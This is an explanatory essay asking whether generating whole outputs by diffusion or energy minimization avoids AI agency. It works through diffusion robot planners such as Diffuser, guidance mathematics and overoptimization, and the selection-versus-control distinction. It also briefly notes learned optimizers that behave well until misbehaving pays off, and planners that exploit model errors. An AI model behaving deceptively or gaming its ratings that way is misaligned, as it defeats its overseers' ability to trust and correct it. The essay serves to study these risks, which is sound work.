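# Does generating whole outputs by diffusion or energy minimization avoid agency?

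## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Diffusion models and energy-based models are machine-learning systems that produce an output as a whole. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into an image, a text or a plan for a robot through many small corrections, each of which can change every part of the output. An energy-based model assigns each candidate output a number, called its energy, which is lower for better or likelier candidates. A search procedure then looks for a candidate with low energy. Most chatbots instead run on autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it.

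Image generators such as DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion made diffusion famous. Roboticists also use it to plan robots' movements, and since 2025 companies have released language models that generate text by diffusion.

Much of the concern about advanced AI is about agents. An agent, in the sense used here, chooses its outputs for what they will bring about, and would choose differently if their effects were different. A chess program seems to do this, and so does a software agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another. When a user asks an image generator for a lighthouse at dusk, a grey blur sharpens into a lighthouse, and the generator doesn't seem to choose anything. This contrast suggests that whole-output generation is not agency, or at least that it is a safer way to build capable systems than sequential decision-making, where a system chooses one action,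 observes the result and then chooses the next.

Hardly anyone has defended the unqualified claim that generating whole outputs by diffusion or energy minimization avoids agency. People have defended narrower claims that depend on different facts about a system, so one of them can be true of a system when another is not.

### Four claims in one

According to the no-choices thesis, the most literal version of the claim, a system that refines its whole output together is not an agent, because agency requires a sequence of choices and such a system never makes one. The premise appears in *Gemini Diffusion*, Google DeepMind's product page for an experimental text model, which contrasts writing one token at a time with refining noise step by step. But Google DeepMind uses the contrast to make a point about speed, coherence and error correction, and draws no conclusion about safety. Yann LeCun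 comes closer to a safety claim, since he wants to replace token-by-token generation with planning by energy minimization and expects the result to be more controllable. But he describes that design as an agent with objectives, so he can't be counted as a defender of the thesis either.

According to the imitation thesis, a model that learns to reproduce its training data produces typical outputs and does not push towards extreme ones. Jacob Cannell defended a version of this in a 2022 online dispute about diffusion planners. Engineers design image diffusion models to reproduce their training images, but in practice the models blend elements into new pictures that make sense, a long-standing puzzle that Quanta Magazine reported on in 2025. So the thesis has to mean that outputs stay within the range of the data, not that they are copies, and the data may contain agents. *The Scientist AI*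 (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, points out that a language model sampling human-like text often behaves agentically through imitation, because the humans who wrote the text are agents.

The no-persistence thesis concerns time. An image generator starts each request from fresh noise, keeps nothing from the last one and gets no feedback on its picture's effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closest to stating this as a safety property. In it, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose an AI without persistent goals or awareness of its own situation. They argue that any plan to take control from humans would be long and complex, so AIs that can plan over long periods are especially dangerous. Their proposal does not depend on diffusion, and a chatbot that forgets each conversation partly shares this lack of persistence.

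The training thesis is the best developed of the four. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. The system's training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no training signal may depend on what the predictions cause once somebody uses them. Training then does not directly favour a predictor that steers events. Fitting a model to a fixed collection of images seems similar, since nothing in the procedure measures how the model's images affect people.

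Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training moves through the space of possible predictors and how rare the dangerous ones are. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the pipeline step that separates facts from claims people have made. They state that the guarantee does not stop someone from using the predictor inside an agentic system. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise separates a non-agentic predictor from an external scaffold that receives the goal, develops the plan and proposes the actions.

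None of this depends on whether a model generates its output left to right or all at once. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness with a classifier that has no goal when trained in the ordinary way on its observations, but has a preference when training gives one class double weight. By the same reasoning, a diffusion model that developers fine-tune with reinforcement learning on people's reactions falls outside the training thesis, while an autoregressive model fitted only to a fixed dataset may fall inside it.

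### From noise to an output

The imitation thesis depends on some mathematics, which one variable is enough to show. Let x be a candidate output and E(x) its energy. The standard way to turn energies into probabilities is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, or in short p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)),

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all candidates and makes the probabilities add up to one. A candidate whose energy is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times less likely. If its energy is higher by 10, it is about 22,000 times less likely.

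Nobody can compute Z for images or texts, because there are far too many candidates to add up. But a procedure can do without Z if it moves x by the score. The score is the gradient of log p(x), which points in the direction in which a small change to x raises the log-probability fastest. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and Z does not depend on x, the score is −∇E(x), the downhill direction of the energy.

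If E(x) = (x − 3)²/2, the corresponding p(x) is a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is 3 − x. Gradient descent minimizes this energy by moving x towards 3, the single point with the lowest energy. At x = 0, the energy is 4.5 and the score is 3, so one step with step size 0.1 moves x to 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and lowers the energy to about 3.65. Each further step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after fifty steps x is within 0.02 of 3.

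A Langevin step is the same step plus noise:

new x = x + η × score + √(2η) × z,

where η is the step size and z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With η = 0.1 the factor in front of z is about 0.447. Suppose the draw is −0.8. Then x moves from 0 to 0 + 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, and the energy goes *up*, to about 4.68. Any one step can go the wrong way like this. Over many steps x drifts towards 3 and then keeps wandering around it, spending roughly two thirds of its time between 2 and 4, as the bell curve prescribes.

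The same energy function can be used in two ways. Minimization returns the lowest-energy candidate, while Langevin sampling returns a typical one. The gap between their total energies grows with the number of variables. With 10,000 independent variables, each with the energy above, the minimizer reaches a total energy of 0, while a typical sample has a total of about 5,000. A real dataset of that kind would contain essentially nothing like the minimizer's answer. The imitation thesis therefore has some support for systems that sample but very little for systems that minimize, and an engineer can gradually turn a sampler into a minimizer by reducing the noise.

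A diffusion model learns the score without anyone writing down an energy. Training takes real examples, adds random noise at many known levels, and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate each clean example from its noisy version. This yields the score because, by a standard identity, the best estimate of the clean value equals the noisy value plus the noise variance times the score of the noisy distribution. In the running example, let the clean values follow the bell curve around 3 and add noise of variance 1. The noisy values then have variance 2, so at a noisy value of 0 the score is 3/2, and the best estimate of the clean value is 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. This is halfway between the noisy value and the average, because the two are equally informative. The system generates something new by denoising. It starts from pure noise, applies the network, lowers the noise level a little, and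 repeats until no noise remains.

The base distribution is what the model generates before anyone adds a goal. Guidance adds the goal by also moving, at each denoising step, towards outputs that a second function rates highly. Suppose that function prefers larger x, with weight w. The score becomes 3 − x + w, and the centre of the distribution moves from 3 to 3 + w. At w = 2 the centre is 5, where the base distribution still has 14 per cent of its peak density. At w = 10 the centre is 13, where the base density is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. The network had no training data there, so its estimates are unsupported. If the second function only approximates what its designer wanted, a large w is likely to cause overoptimization, meaning that the rating keeps rising while the result gets worse by the standard the rating was supposed to track.

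### Denoising steps, positions and actions

Discussions of this topic often go wrong over the word "step", which can refer to three different sequences.

Denoising steps are passes of computation inside the machine before the output is finished. Positions are places within an output, such as the words of a text or the moments of a planned movement. Actions are what the system does to the world, and between actions it has a chance to observe the result.

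An image generator runs a series of denoising steps but takes only one action, delivering the picture. An autoregressive chatbot that answers one question fills hundreds of positions in strict order, but it also takes only one action, delivering the answer. Positions and actions are easy to confuse in trajectory planners such as Diffuser, a 2022 system that generates plans by denoising, because the positions are moments in time. Such a planner may fill in the last moment of a plan together with the first, but the robot still has to carry out the plan in order.

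Suppose a robot plans 32 moments ahead, refines each plan in 20 denoising steps, carries out the first 8 moments, looks through its camera and plans again. Over 80 moments it makes 10 plans, runs 200 denoising steps and performs 80 actions. The robot computes all the moments within a plan together. Across plans, it does ordinary sequential decision-making, in what engineers call a replanning loop. The no-choices thesis is therefore true of the positions within a plan, but it is false of the robot's actions, which are the only part of the process that affects anyone.

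The opposite mistake is to treat the denoising itself as agency, with log p as a utility function and each step as an action that raises it. A sampler does not maximize p, as the wandering x in the Langevin example shows, and nothing in the world changes between denoising steps for the system to respond to.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it behaves if its behaviour led to different results. This definition does not depend on how the system computes. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, since it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it.

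In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30, so the mouse chooses right. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change chooses left. It also chooses left if the cheese's probability of being on the right stays at 0.9 but the mouse has learned that the ice now usually makes it slip the wrong way.

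Behaviour can change for many reasons, so a change alone does not establish agency. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a control, in which they cut the link between the choice and its effects and check that the response disappears. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change what it chooses. They prove that an algorithm built on such experiments correctly identifies who is deciding what, provided that every agent acts optimally and the experimenter can make each change in a way the agents can notice. Real systems will meet both conditions only roughly.

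The test gives the intuitive answer that an image generator with fixed weights is not an agent, since its next picture would be the same whatever happened to its earlier ones. But the test also excludes many other systems. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it is not an agent, though the thermostat together with the engineers who would have designed it differently is one. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about reinforcement learning: a learned policy with frozen weights is in general not an agent, while the policy together with the training process that shaped it is. If frozen weights are enough to show that a diffusion model is not an agent, they also show that a game-playing policy trained only to win is not one.

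The result therefore depends on what one counts as part of the system. If the system is a diffusion model and its training on a fixed set of images, the model would have been the same if the images had had different effects, unless those effects had changed which images people collected. If the system also includes fine-tuning on users' reactions, different effects would have produced a different model. Even a model with fixed weights can respond to a change at run time, because its input can contain information about the change. A robot planner that receives new camera images or an updated guidance function may produce a different plan because its actions now lead somewhere else. A language model may also respond differently if its prompt describes the new situation, whether it writes by diffusion or one token at a time.

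### Selection can be strong optimization

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) sorts optimizers into selection and control processes by what they can try. A selection process can construct any candidate, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs only its final choice. Bad candidates use up computing time but do no other harm. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a solution and accepts changes for the worse less often as it proceeds. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten routes and keep the best. It has to steer by partial feedback, and each turn changes which turns remain available. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay that borrows the distinction, compares selection to a device that can teleport its owner to any point in space and back, so that finding a target only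 requires looking.

Energy minimization is close to pure selection. Plain diffusion sampling fits that description less well, because it develops a single candidate and never rates it against others, though here too only the finished output counts. Diffusion fits well when it is guided, or when somebody generates a hundred outputs and keeps the one with the best rating.

A process can optimize strongly without steering anything, so this doesn't support the original suggestion. Demski starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which is how small a target a process hits in the space of possibilities. By this measure, a filter that runs once is weak. Keeping the best of a thousand random candidates hits roughly the top 0.1 per cent, and keeping the best of a million hits the top 0.0001 per cent. A search that uses each result to decide where to look next can hit a far smaller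 target. Natural selection, which repeats selection over generations, produced every living thing.

A more serious problem for the suggestion is that one influential safety argument was about selection to begin with. "Risks from Learned Optimization", the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers (trained models that themselves run an optimization), counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. Energy minimization over plans fits this definition almost exactly. Demski criticizes the definition for leaving out control. He also thinks that explicit planners are the likelier source of deliberate deception, where a system behaves well until misbehaving is to its advantage, although a controller with no internal search could still be badly misaligned in less calculated ways.

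The chess program from the opening contrast combines control and selection. Playing a real game is control, because every move matters and none can be taken back. To pick each move, the program searches through many continuations, which is selection. Demski calls this the best known way to build a powerful controller. A robot that minimizes energy over whole plans, executes the start of one and then plans again has the same structure. Its search can only be as good as its model of the world, but the robot's success depends on what its actions do in the real world.

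Demski offers no formal definition and ends by admitting that he is still somewhat confused. He considers whether selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system rather than two kinds of system. That reading suits diffusion planners well, because selection describes how they arrive at a plan and control describes what happens when something acts on it.

### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous writer porby uses the term "goal agnostic" for the property that many people seem to have in mind when they call a generative model "not an agent". Porby's *FAQ* on the idea sets two conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. Second, the system as a whole must have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, only about how its inputs map to its outputs. The second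 condition is weak by itself. Porby imagines a box with a switch between InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which works towards the worst possible outcome. The box has no unconditional preferences, but it would still be terrible to own. The first condition is meant to exclude it, though porby grants that "negligible" is a matter of degree and that a user can still prompt a goal-agnostic model into playing a character with goals. In the discussion under the *FAQ*, porby adds that the training process is not goal agnostic even when the model it produces is. A commenter there objects that a powerful system with no preferences might not check its own plans for irreversible side effects, a risk porby classes as accidental misuse by humans. The definition does not mention diffusion or energy, and porby's leading example of a useful goal-agnostic system is a large language model that writes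 one token at a time.

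## Diffuser and the robot policies that followed it

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner for robots. Its designers wanted to use one trained model for many tasks, including tasks that did not come up in training, so they kept goals out of the generative model and supplied a goal only when the planner ran. The same network can run with or without a goal, which helps to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the diffusion.

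### Why plan by diffusion

Planners in model-based reinforcement learning usually have two parts: a network that has learned to predict the next state of the world from the current state and an action, and an optimizer that searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. According to Janner and colleagues, this combination rarely works as described, because the network makes errors and a strong optimizer finds the plans that benefit from those errors. If the network wrongly predicts that a certain jerk of a robot's arm will land a block on top of a tower, the optimizer picks a sequence with that jerk, and the robot throws the block on the floor. Such plans look more like adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a network) than like good plans. Many engineers therefore use a weaker optimizer, such as one that tries some random action sequences and keeps the best.

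Diffuser instead plans within the generative model, so that drawing a sample and making a plan are nearly the same operation. This is an engineering use of the imitation thesis. A model trained on recordings of real movements should rarely generate an impossible movement, so a planner that samples from it should rarely plan one.

### How Diffuser makes a plan

Diffuser represents a trajectory as an array with two rows:

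s₀ s₁ s₂ … s_T
a₀ a₁ a₂ … a_T

Each column of the array is one moment. The upper row holds the states, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the lower row holds the actions. The network handles the array much as an image model handles a grid of pixels. The designers train the network on recorded trajectories, without rewards.

The network generates all the columns together because a plan depends on its end as well as its beginning. A robot's first step towards a door, for example, depends on where the door is. Each denoising step uses only neighbouring moments to adjust each part of the plan, but over many steps these local corrections spread until the whole plan is consistent. This also lets Diffuser combine pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight paths where they crossed.

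A plan also has to start where the robot is. After every denoising step, Diffuser overwrites the plan's first state with the robot's actual state, and later denoising steps adjust the rest of the plan to fit. The technique comes from image editing, where a model fills in the missing part of a photograph around the known pixels. Diffuser can set a destination the same way, by overwriting the last state with the goal.

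For tasks where the robot should collect reward instead of reaching a known state, the planner needs a guidance function, J. This is a second network, which learns from the same recordings to predict a trajectory's total reward. Diffuser then aims to sample from a new distribution,

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) × exp(J(τ)),

where τ is a trajectory and p is the base distribution. The exponential comes from a convention. Each moment counts as a success with probability exp(r), where r is the reward at that moment, shifted so that it is never above zero. The probability that every moment is a success is the product of these terms, which equals the exponential of the summed rewards. In terms of energy, guidance changes a plan's energy from E(τ) to E(τ) − J(τ). Adding a constant to J makes no difference, because it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

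Suppose a robot has three possible plans, with base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and predicted rewards J of 0, 1 and 3. Guided sampling multiplies each probability by exp(J), giving 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, then rescales them to sum to one, giving 67, 18 and 15 per cent. The third plan becomes about fifteen times more likely, but the first still has the highest probability. If we add an impossible plan with a base probability of one in a billion and a mistaken predicted reward of 10, an optimizer that maximizes only J will always pick it. Guided sampling picks it about once in 60,000 attempts, though doubling J would raise that to about 8 per cent.

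The formula is also the solution to an optimization problem. Let q be any distribution over plans, and let KL(q‖p) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q departs from p. Writing Z for the total of p × exp(J) over all plans, a line of algebra gives

(average of J under q) − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖p̃).

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence on the right is never negative, reaching zero only when q equals p̃. So p̃ maximizes average reward minus a penalty for departing from the data. Guided diffusion optimizes in this sense, although no single sample has to be the best plan.

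Diffuser only approximates this distribution. At each denoising step, it multiplies the gradient of J by a chosen strength and by the variance of that step's noise, then adds the result to the denoising correction.

When Diffuser finishes a plan, it executes only the first action. It then observes the new state and generates another plan from noise. All the denoising therefore happens between actions, inside a replanning loop. V-JEPA 2, Meta's energy-minimizing robot planner, runs the same kind of loop.

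Planning from scratch before every action is slow, so Janner and colleagues also tried adding some noise to the previous plan and denoising from there, which carries part of the old plan into the new one. On a simulated walking task, this let them use a tenth of the usual denoising steps with little loss of performance.

### Mazes, blocks and walking robots

In the maze experiments, the only reward is a single point at a goal that may be hundreds of steps away. Scores are scaled so that anything above 100 is better than a reference expert's score. Diffuser scored 113.9, 121.5 and 123.0 in the small, medium and large mazes, an average of 119.5. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a reinforcement-learning method that also learns from recordings, averaged 47.0. A conventional optimizer averaged only 16.2, even though it used the simulator's true physics and so had no model errors to exploit, which suggests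 that searching over long plans is hard in itself. When the goal was placed randomly for each run, Diffuser averaged 129.4 without retraining, while IQL's average fell to 16.9.

In the maze runs, Diffuser made one plan from start to goal and followed it open loop, without observing or replanning on the way. This is as close as any robot experiment here comes to the no-choices thesis, but it counts against the thesis because the system still went wherever the experimenters put the goal, even though it produced its whole course of action together and never chose again.

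For block stacking, the designers trained a single Diffuser model on 10,000 trajectories from PDDLStream, a conventional symbolic planner. On a scale where 100 is perfect execution, Diffuser scored 58.7 at building the tallest tower it could, 45.6 at stacking blocks in a given order, and 58.9 at rearranging them to match a target. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), another reinforcement-learning method, scored 24.4 on the first task and zero on the other two. On the last two tasks, guidance steered Diffuser toward plans that ended in the right arrangement and kept the gripper in contact with the block. On the first task, Diffuser sampled from its base distribution without guidance. It still built towers because its training trajectories came from a planner that was building them.

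The third set of experiments used simulated running and walking robots, with nine sets of recordings of varying quality. Diffuser averaged 77.5, against 51.9 for plain imitation. On recordings of the one-legged Hopper that mix good and bad attempts, imitation scored 18.1 and Diffuser 93.6. On one set of HalfCheetah recordings they were nearly equal, with imitation at 42.6 and Diffuser at 42.8. Trajectory Transformer, which generates a trajectory one token at a time, had the highest average, 78.9. In these experiments, generating the whole plan together had no clear advantage or disadvantage over generating it in order.

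Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser as an ordinary prediction model inside a conventional optimizer, but the combination did no better than random. They take this as a sign that Diffuser's strength comes from joining modelling and planning rather than from more accurate predictions.

### Decision Diffuser puts the goal inside the network

A planner can do without a separate guidance function. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which learns from trajectories labelled with their return, or total reward. The network receives the return as an extra input, scaled from 0 to 1, and learns what trajectories with that return look like. To get a good plan, the operator sets the input to 1. The designers wanted to avoid training a network to estimate future rewards, because that training is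 often unstable.

Setting the input to 1 is not enough when most of the recordings are mediocre. At each denoising step, the network therefore computes its correction twice, with the label and without it, and the planner exaggerates the difference:

correction = unlabelled + ω × (labelled − unlabelled).

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary labelled correction, and a larger ω overshoots it. By Bayes' rule, the labelled probability of a trajectory divided by its unlabelled probability is proportional to the probability that the trajectory has the label. The method is therefore meant to follow the same formula as Diffuser, with J equal to ω × log p(high return | τ). The guidance function is still present, but it is implicit in one network instead of explicit in a second. Ajay and colleagues also reduce the random noise in each denoising step, which makes the sampler somewhat more like a minimizer.

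The label can be something other than a return. In one illustration, each training trajectory of a simple robot had one of two labels: "ended inside a large circle" or "ended outside a smaller circle with the same centre". When the designers applied both labels at once, the planner generated trajectories that ended in the ring between the circles. The designers combined skills that the network had learned from separate demonstrations in the same way.

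Decision Diffuser also generates only the states. The forces at a robot's joints change more abruptly than its positions and are harder to model, so a second network predicts which action leads from the current state to the next planned one. The robot executes that action, observes and plans again, as with Diffuser.

### Picking the best of many plans

By 2025 there were many such planners, and their designers had made different choices. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which of these choices matter. They searched for the best combination, which they call Diffusion Veteran, and then changed one component at a time. The table gives average scores on three groups of tasks: a simulated arm doing jobs in a kitchen, a many-legged robot walking through a maze, and the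 simple mazes from the Diffuser experiments. Lu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

| Method | Kitchen | Legged maze | Simple maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 40.7 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Diffuser | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 65.8 | 3.0 | not reported |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |

Generating only states, as Decision Diffuser does, helped on the harder robots. Spacing the columns several steps apart also helped, and it lets a plan of the same size reach further ahead. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, beat the convolutional network of earlier planners on eight of nine tasks. In the kitchen tasks, the Transformer linked moments about 25 steps apart whether the columns were one step or four steps apart, so it had apparently learned a long-range regularity in the task itself.

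Diffusion Veteran uses no guidance while it denoises. It generates plans from the base distribution and picks the one with the highest return predicted by a network called a critic. This worked better than both kinds of guidance in the two maze groups and slightly worse than Decision Diffuser's kind in the kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest that picking works well when many of the recordings are already close to optimal, which was true of the mazes but not of the kitchen.

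Picking from finished plans also limits the effect of a faulty critic. Every candidate is an ordinary sample, so a plan with a base probability of one in a billion has about one chance in ten million of appearing among 100 candidates, whatever score the critic gives it. Guidance can steer sampling towards such a plan. Lu and colleagues measured only returns, though, and left safety to future work. Unguided samples can also be bad plans. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) warns that diffusion planners cannot guarantee feasible plans, because sampling is random, and proposes merging many sampled trajectories before acting.

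### Robot policies that only imitate

A policy is a rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does. Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from human demonstrations. It uses no reward or guidance function and doesn't predict future states. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) describes the training examples as short windows from the demonstrations, each pairing recent observations with the actions that followed. The network learns to remove noise from the actions, given the observations. A typical policy has more than 100 million parameters but learns from only 50 to 200 demonstrations.

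At run time the robot denoises a short sequence of actions, executes some of them, observes and generates a new sequence. This method is still in use. *Hierarchical Audio-Visual-Proprioceptive Fusion for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses the same loop to run such a policy with sound as well as images as input.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, generates robot movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a recorded action a with random noise z in some proportion t, which gives t × a + (1 − t) × z. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, a − z. If the recorded value is 4 and the noise is −1, the halfway point is 1.5 and the direction is 5. Many lines between noise values and actions pass close to any given point, so the network learns their average direction. To generate an action, the robot starts with noise and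 follows the predicted directions for a few steps.

The company's π0.6 model, the basis of the reinforcement-learning version described below, writes its high-level decisions one token at a time but generates each short stretch of movement as a whole. A language model with 4 billion parameters first writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller network then generates the joint and gripper commands by flow matching, with the text as part of its input.

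### Denoising or remembering

Two studies from 2025 suggest that diffusion policies mostly don't learn the whole range of what experts do, though in theory they should. Roboticists often gave this ability as the reason for diffusion's success. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that outputs the average will hit the obstacle, while a sampler should go left on some runs and right on others.

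He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a Diffusion Policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then moved the cup to places in between, into an area they had left out of the demonstrations, and beyond the view of one camera. In every case, the policy almost exactly replayed a recorded movement. If it had learned to grasp in general, a cup halfway between two training positions should have produced a movement halfway between the recorded ones. When He and colleagues replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced one of the recorded movements.

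They then built an explicit lookup table. A small network finds the recorded observation most similar to the current one, and the robot performs the movement stored with it. On familiar cup positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time. The table took 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy, and used less than a hundredth of the memory. It could also flag a scene unlike any of the recorded observations, so that the robot could fall back on a safe behaviour.

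Memorization is expected, because the exact solution to the denoising objective on a finite dataset can only reproduce training examples. Large image models appear to avoid this because they are trained on far more data. In a small-scale experiment by He and colleagues, a large network trained on 20 points from the outline of a star roughly reproduced those points, but with 100,000 points it learned the outline. They caution that their robot results come from small datasets and may not hold for larger ones.

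Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, asked whether robots need generative models for imitation. On 28 benchmarks, they took the networks that roboticists use for diffusion and flow matching and trained them to output an action in one pass. Flow matching was better by more than 5 per cent on only a handful of tasks, all of which demanded high precision.

Pan and colleagues also looked for the left-or-right behaviour in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They chose positions from which going round the block either way is equally good, and the generated actions all went to one side. Averaging 64 generated actions should ruin a policy that goes either way, but it lowered the success rate only from 0.97 to 0.95 on the pushing task, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a precise tool-hanging task. Their explanation is that demonstrations are few and observations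 are detailed, so the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same situation.

The remaining advantage on precise tasks came from training with noise and refining a first guess. A policy that refines its guess only once, with noise added to the input of the second pass during training, did about as well as flow matching. On the hardest group of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time, against 81.6 for flow matching and 78.0 for the one-pass network. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to a tendency to output plausible actions even when an observation is unfamiliar.

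The two findings are compatible but different, since a plausible action need not be a stored one. They have the same implication for agency. If a one-pass network imitates almost as well as a diffusion model on most tasks, then any safety these policies have comes mainly from imitation, and an engineer could get it without diffusion.

### Learning from success

Imitation also limits a robot to doing, at best, about as well as its demonstrations. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence improved its flow-matching model with a reinforcement learning method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with a human taking over to correct it, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt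 receives a large penalty.

The value function gives every action an advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. Suppose it predicts that folding a shirt will take 40 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 24 more. The robot has used ten steps and shortened the job by sixteen, so its advantage is 6. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the training example gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise a negative one. The model trains on both good and bad attempts, and in operation it is given the positive label. This is close to Decision Diffuser's method, except that the label marks better-than-usual actions instead of high return.

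The mathematics is familiar too. If training maximizes reward but charges for departing from an earlier policy, the best new policy is

new policy ∝ old policy × exp(advantage / β),

where β sets the size of the charge. This has the same form as Diffuser's p × exp(J), and RECAP uses a close variant. Amin and colleagues preferred adjusting the threshold to using strong guidance, which can push actions to extremes and make the robot aggressive.

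On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One espresso-making run lasted 13 hours. Physical Intelligence published a successor, π0.7, in April 2026. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) lists it under a title describing a "steerable" generalist model.

*ExToken* (2026) explains that RECAP is offline reinforcement learning, but its policy still trains by supervised learning, as in imitation learning. The consequences of the robot's actions affect training through the labels, so the change from imitation learning would be easy to miss from the training objective alone.

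### The four theses with and without a goal

The no-choices thesis fails for both guided planners and imitators. Both act, observe and generate again, so their next actions depend on the effects of their last ones. A guided planner such as Diffuser can also respond to a new goal without retraining. If an experimenter moves the goal in its maze, the whole plan changes, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires. A pure imitator with fixed weights can't take in a new goal unless its designers add an input for it, such as the language instructions that π0.6 accepts.

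Guidance weakens the imitation thesis because it is meant to make rewarding plans more common than they are in the data. The thesis still partly holds for a mildly guided planner, since strange plans still have a low base probability. It holds up well for a pure imitator, and is almost literally true of He and colleagues' small-data policy. But a familiar movement can still be the wrong one, as with the robot that grasps because a camera shows it a cat. The unguided block-stacker also shows that a model can learn purposeful behaviour from its data without any reward.

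The no-persistence thesis is harder to judge. Diffuser keeps no memory between plans unless it starts from the previous one, but the program around it supplies the same J every time, so the goal persists even when the plan does not. A pure imitator has no explicit goal to carry over, but it can still continue a task, because an image of a half-folded shirt is enough to prompt the next fold. Engineers also have a reason to add memory. In simulations for *Action-Effect Memory Pretraining for Robot Manipulation* (2026), a Diffusion Policy succeeded at handing over a block 36 per cent of the time when it saw only the current image, and 96 per cent of the time when it also had a compact summary of its past actions and their effects. The summary records events rather than a goal, but a policy that uses it hardly starts afresh each time.

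The training thesis gives its least expected result with Diffuser, which seems to meet the condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance and yet pursues rewards once its parts are assembled into a planner. It seems to meet the condition because both of its networks learn from fixed recordings, and no training signal depends on what its own plans bring about. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this kind of use. A policy that only imitates also meets the condition, and it has no added component that seeks reward. Even then the condition can fail if engineers test several saved versions of the policy and keep the one that succeeds most often, because they are selecting it for its effects. RECAP makes that selection the purpose of training, so the thesis no longer applies to the robot, although the robot still generates each movement as a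 whole.

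## The 2022 dispute over whether a diffusion planner fails safely

Guidance pushes a planner towards plans that a second network rates highly, and that network can be wrong. If the imitation thesis holds, a diffusion planner should fail mildly when the ratings are wrong, because its plans still have to resemble its data. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, argued for something close to this in 2022, in a comment thread on an essay about a different subject.

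Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) listed gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, so an AI that learned them almost correctly but missed one part would bring about a terrible future. Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all, yet systems that learn to generate faces don't make that kind of error.

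### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, replied that he would take notice when the *most* face-like image looked human. He meant the image that scores highest on a classifier, a network that rates how likely an image is to contain a face. Repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to raise that score usually produces an eerie pattern, because the classifier has only learned to tell faces from the other things in its training images. Soares accepted that AI systems can learn what a face is, but he doubted that searching for the highest score would produce one.

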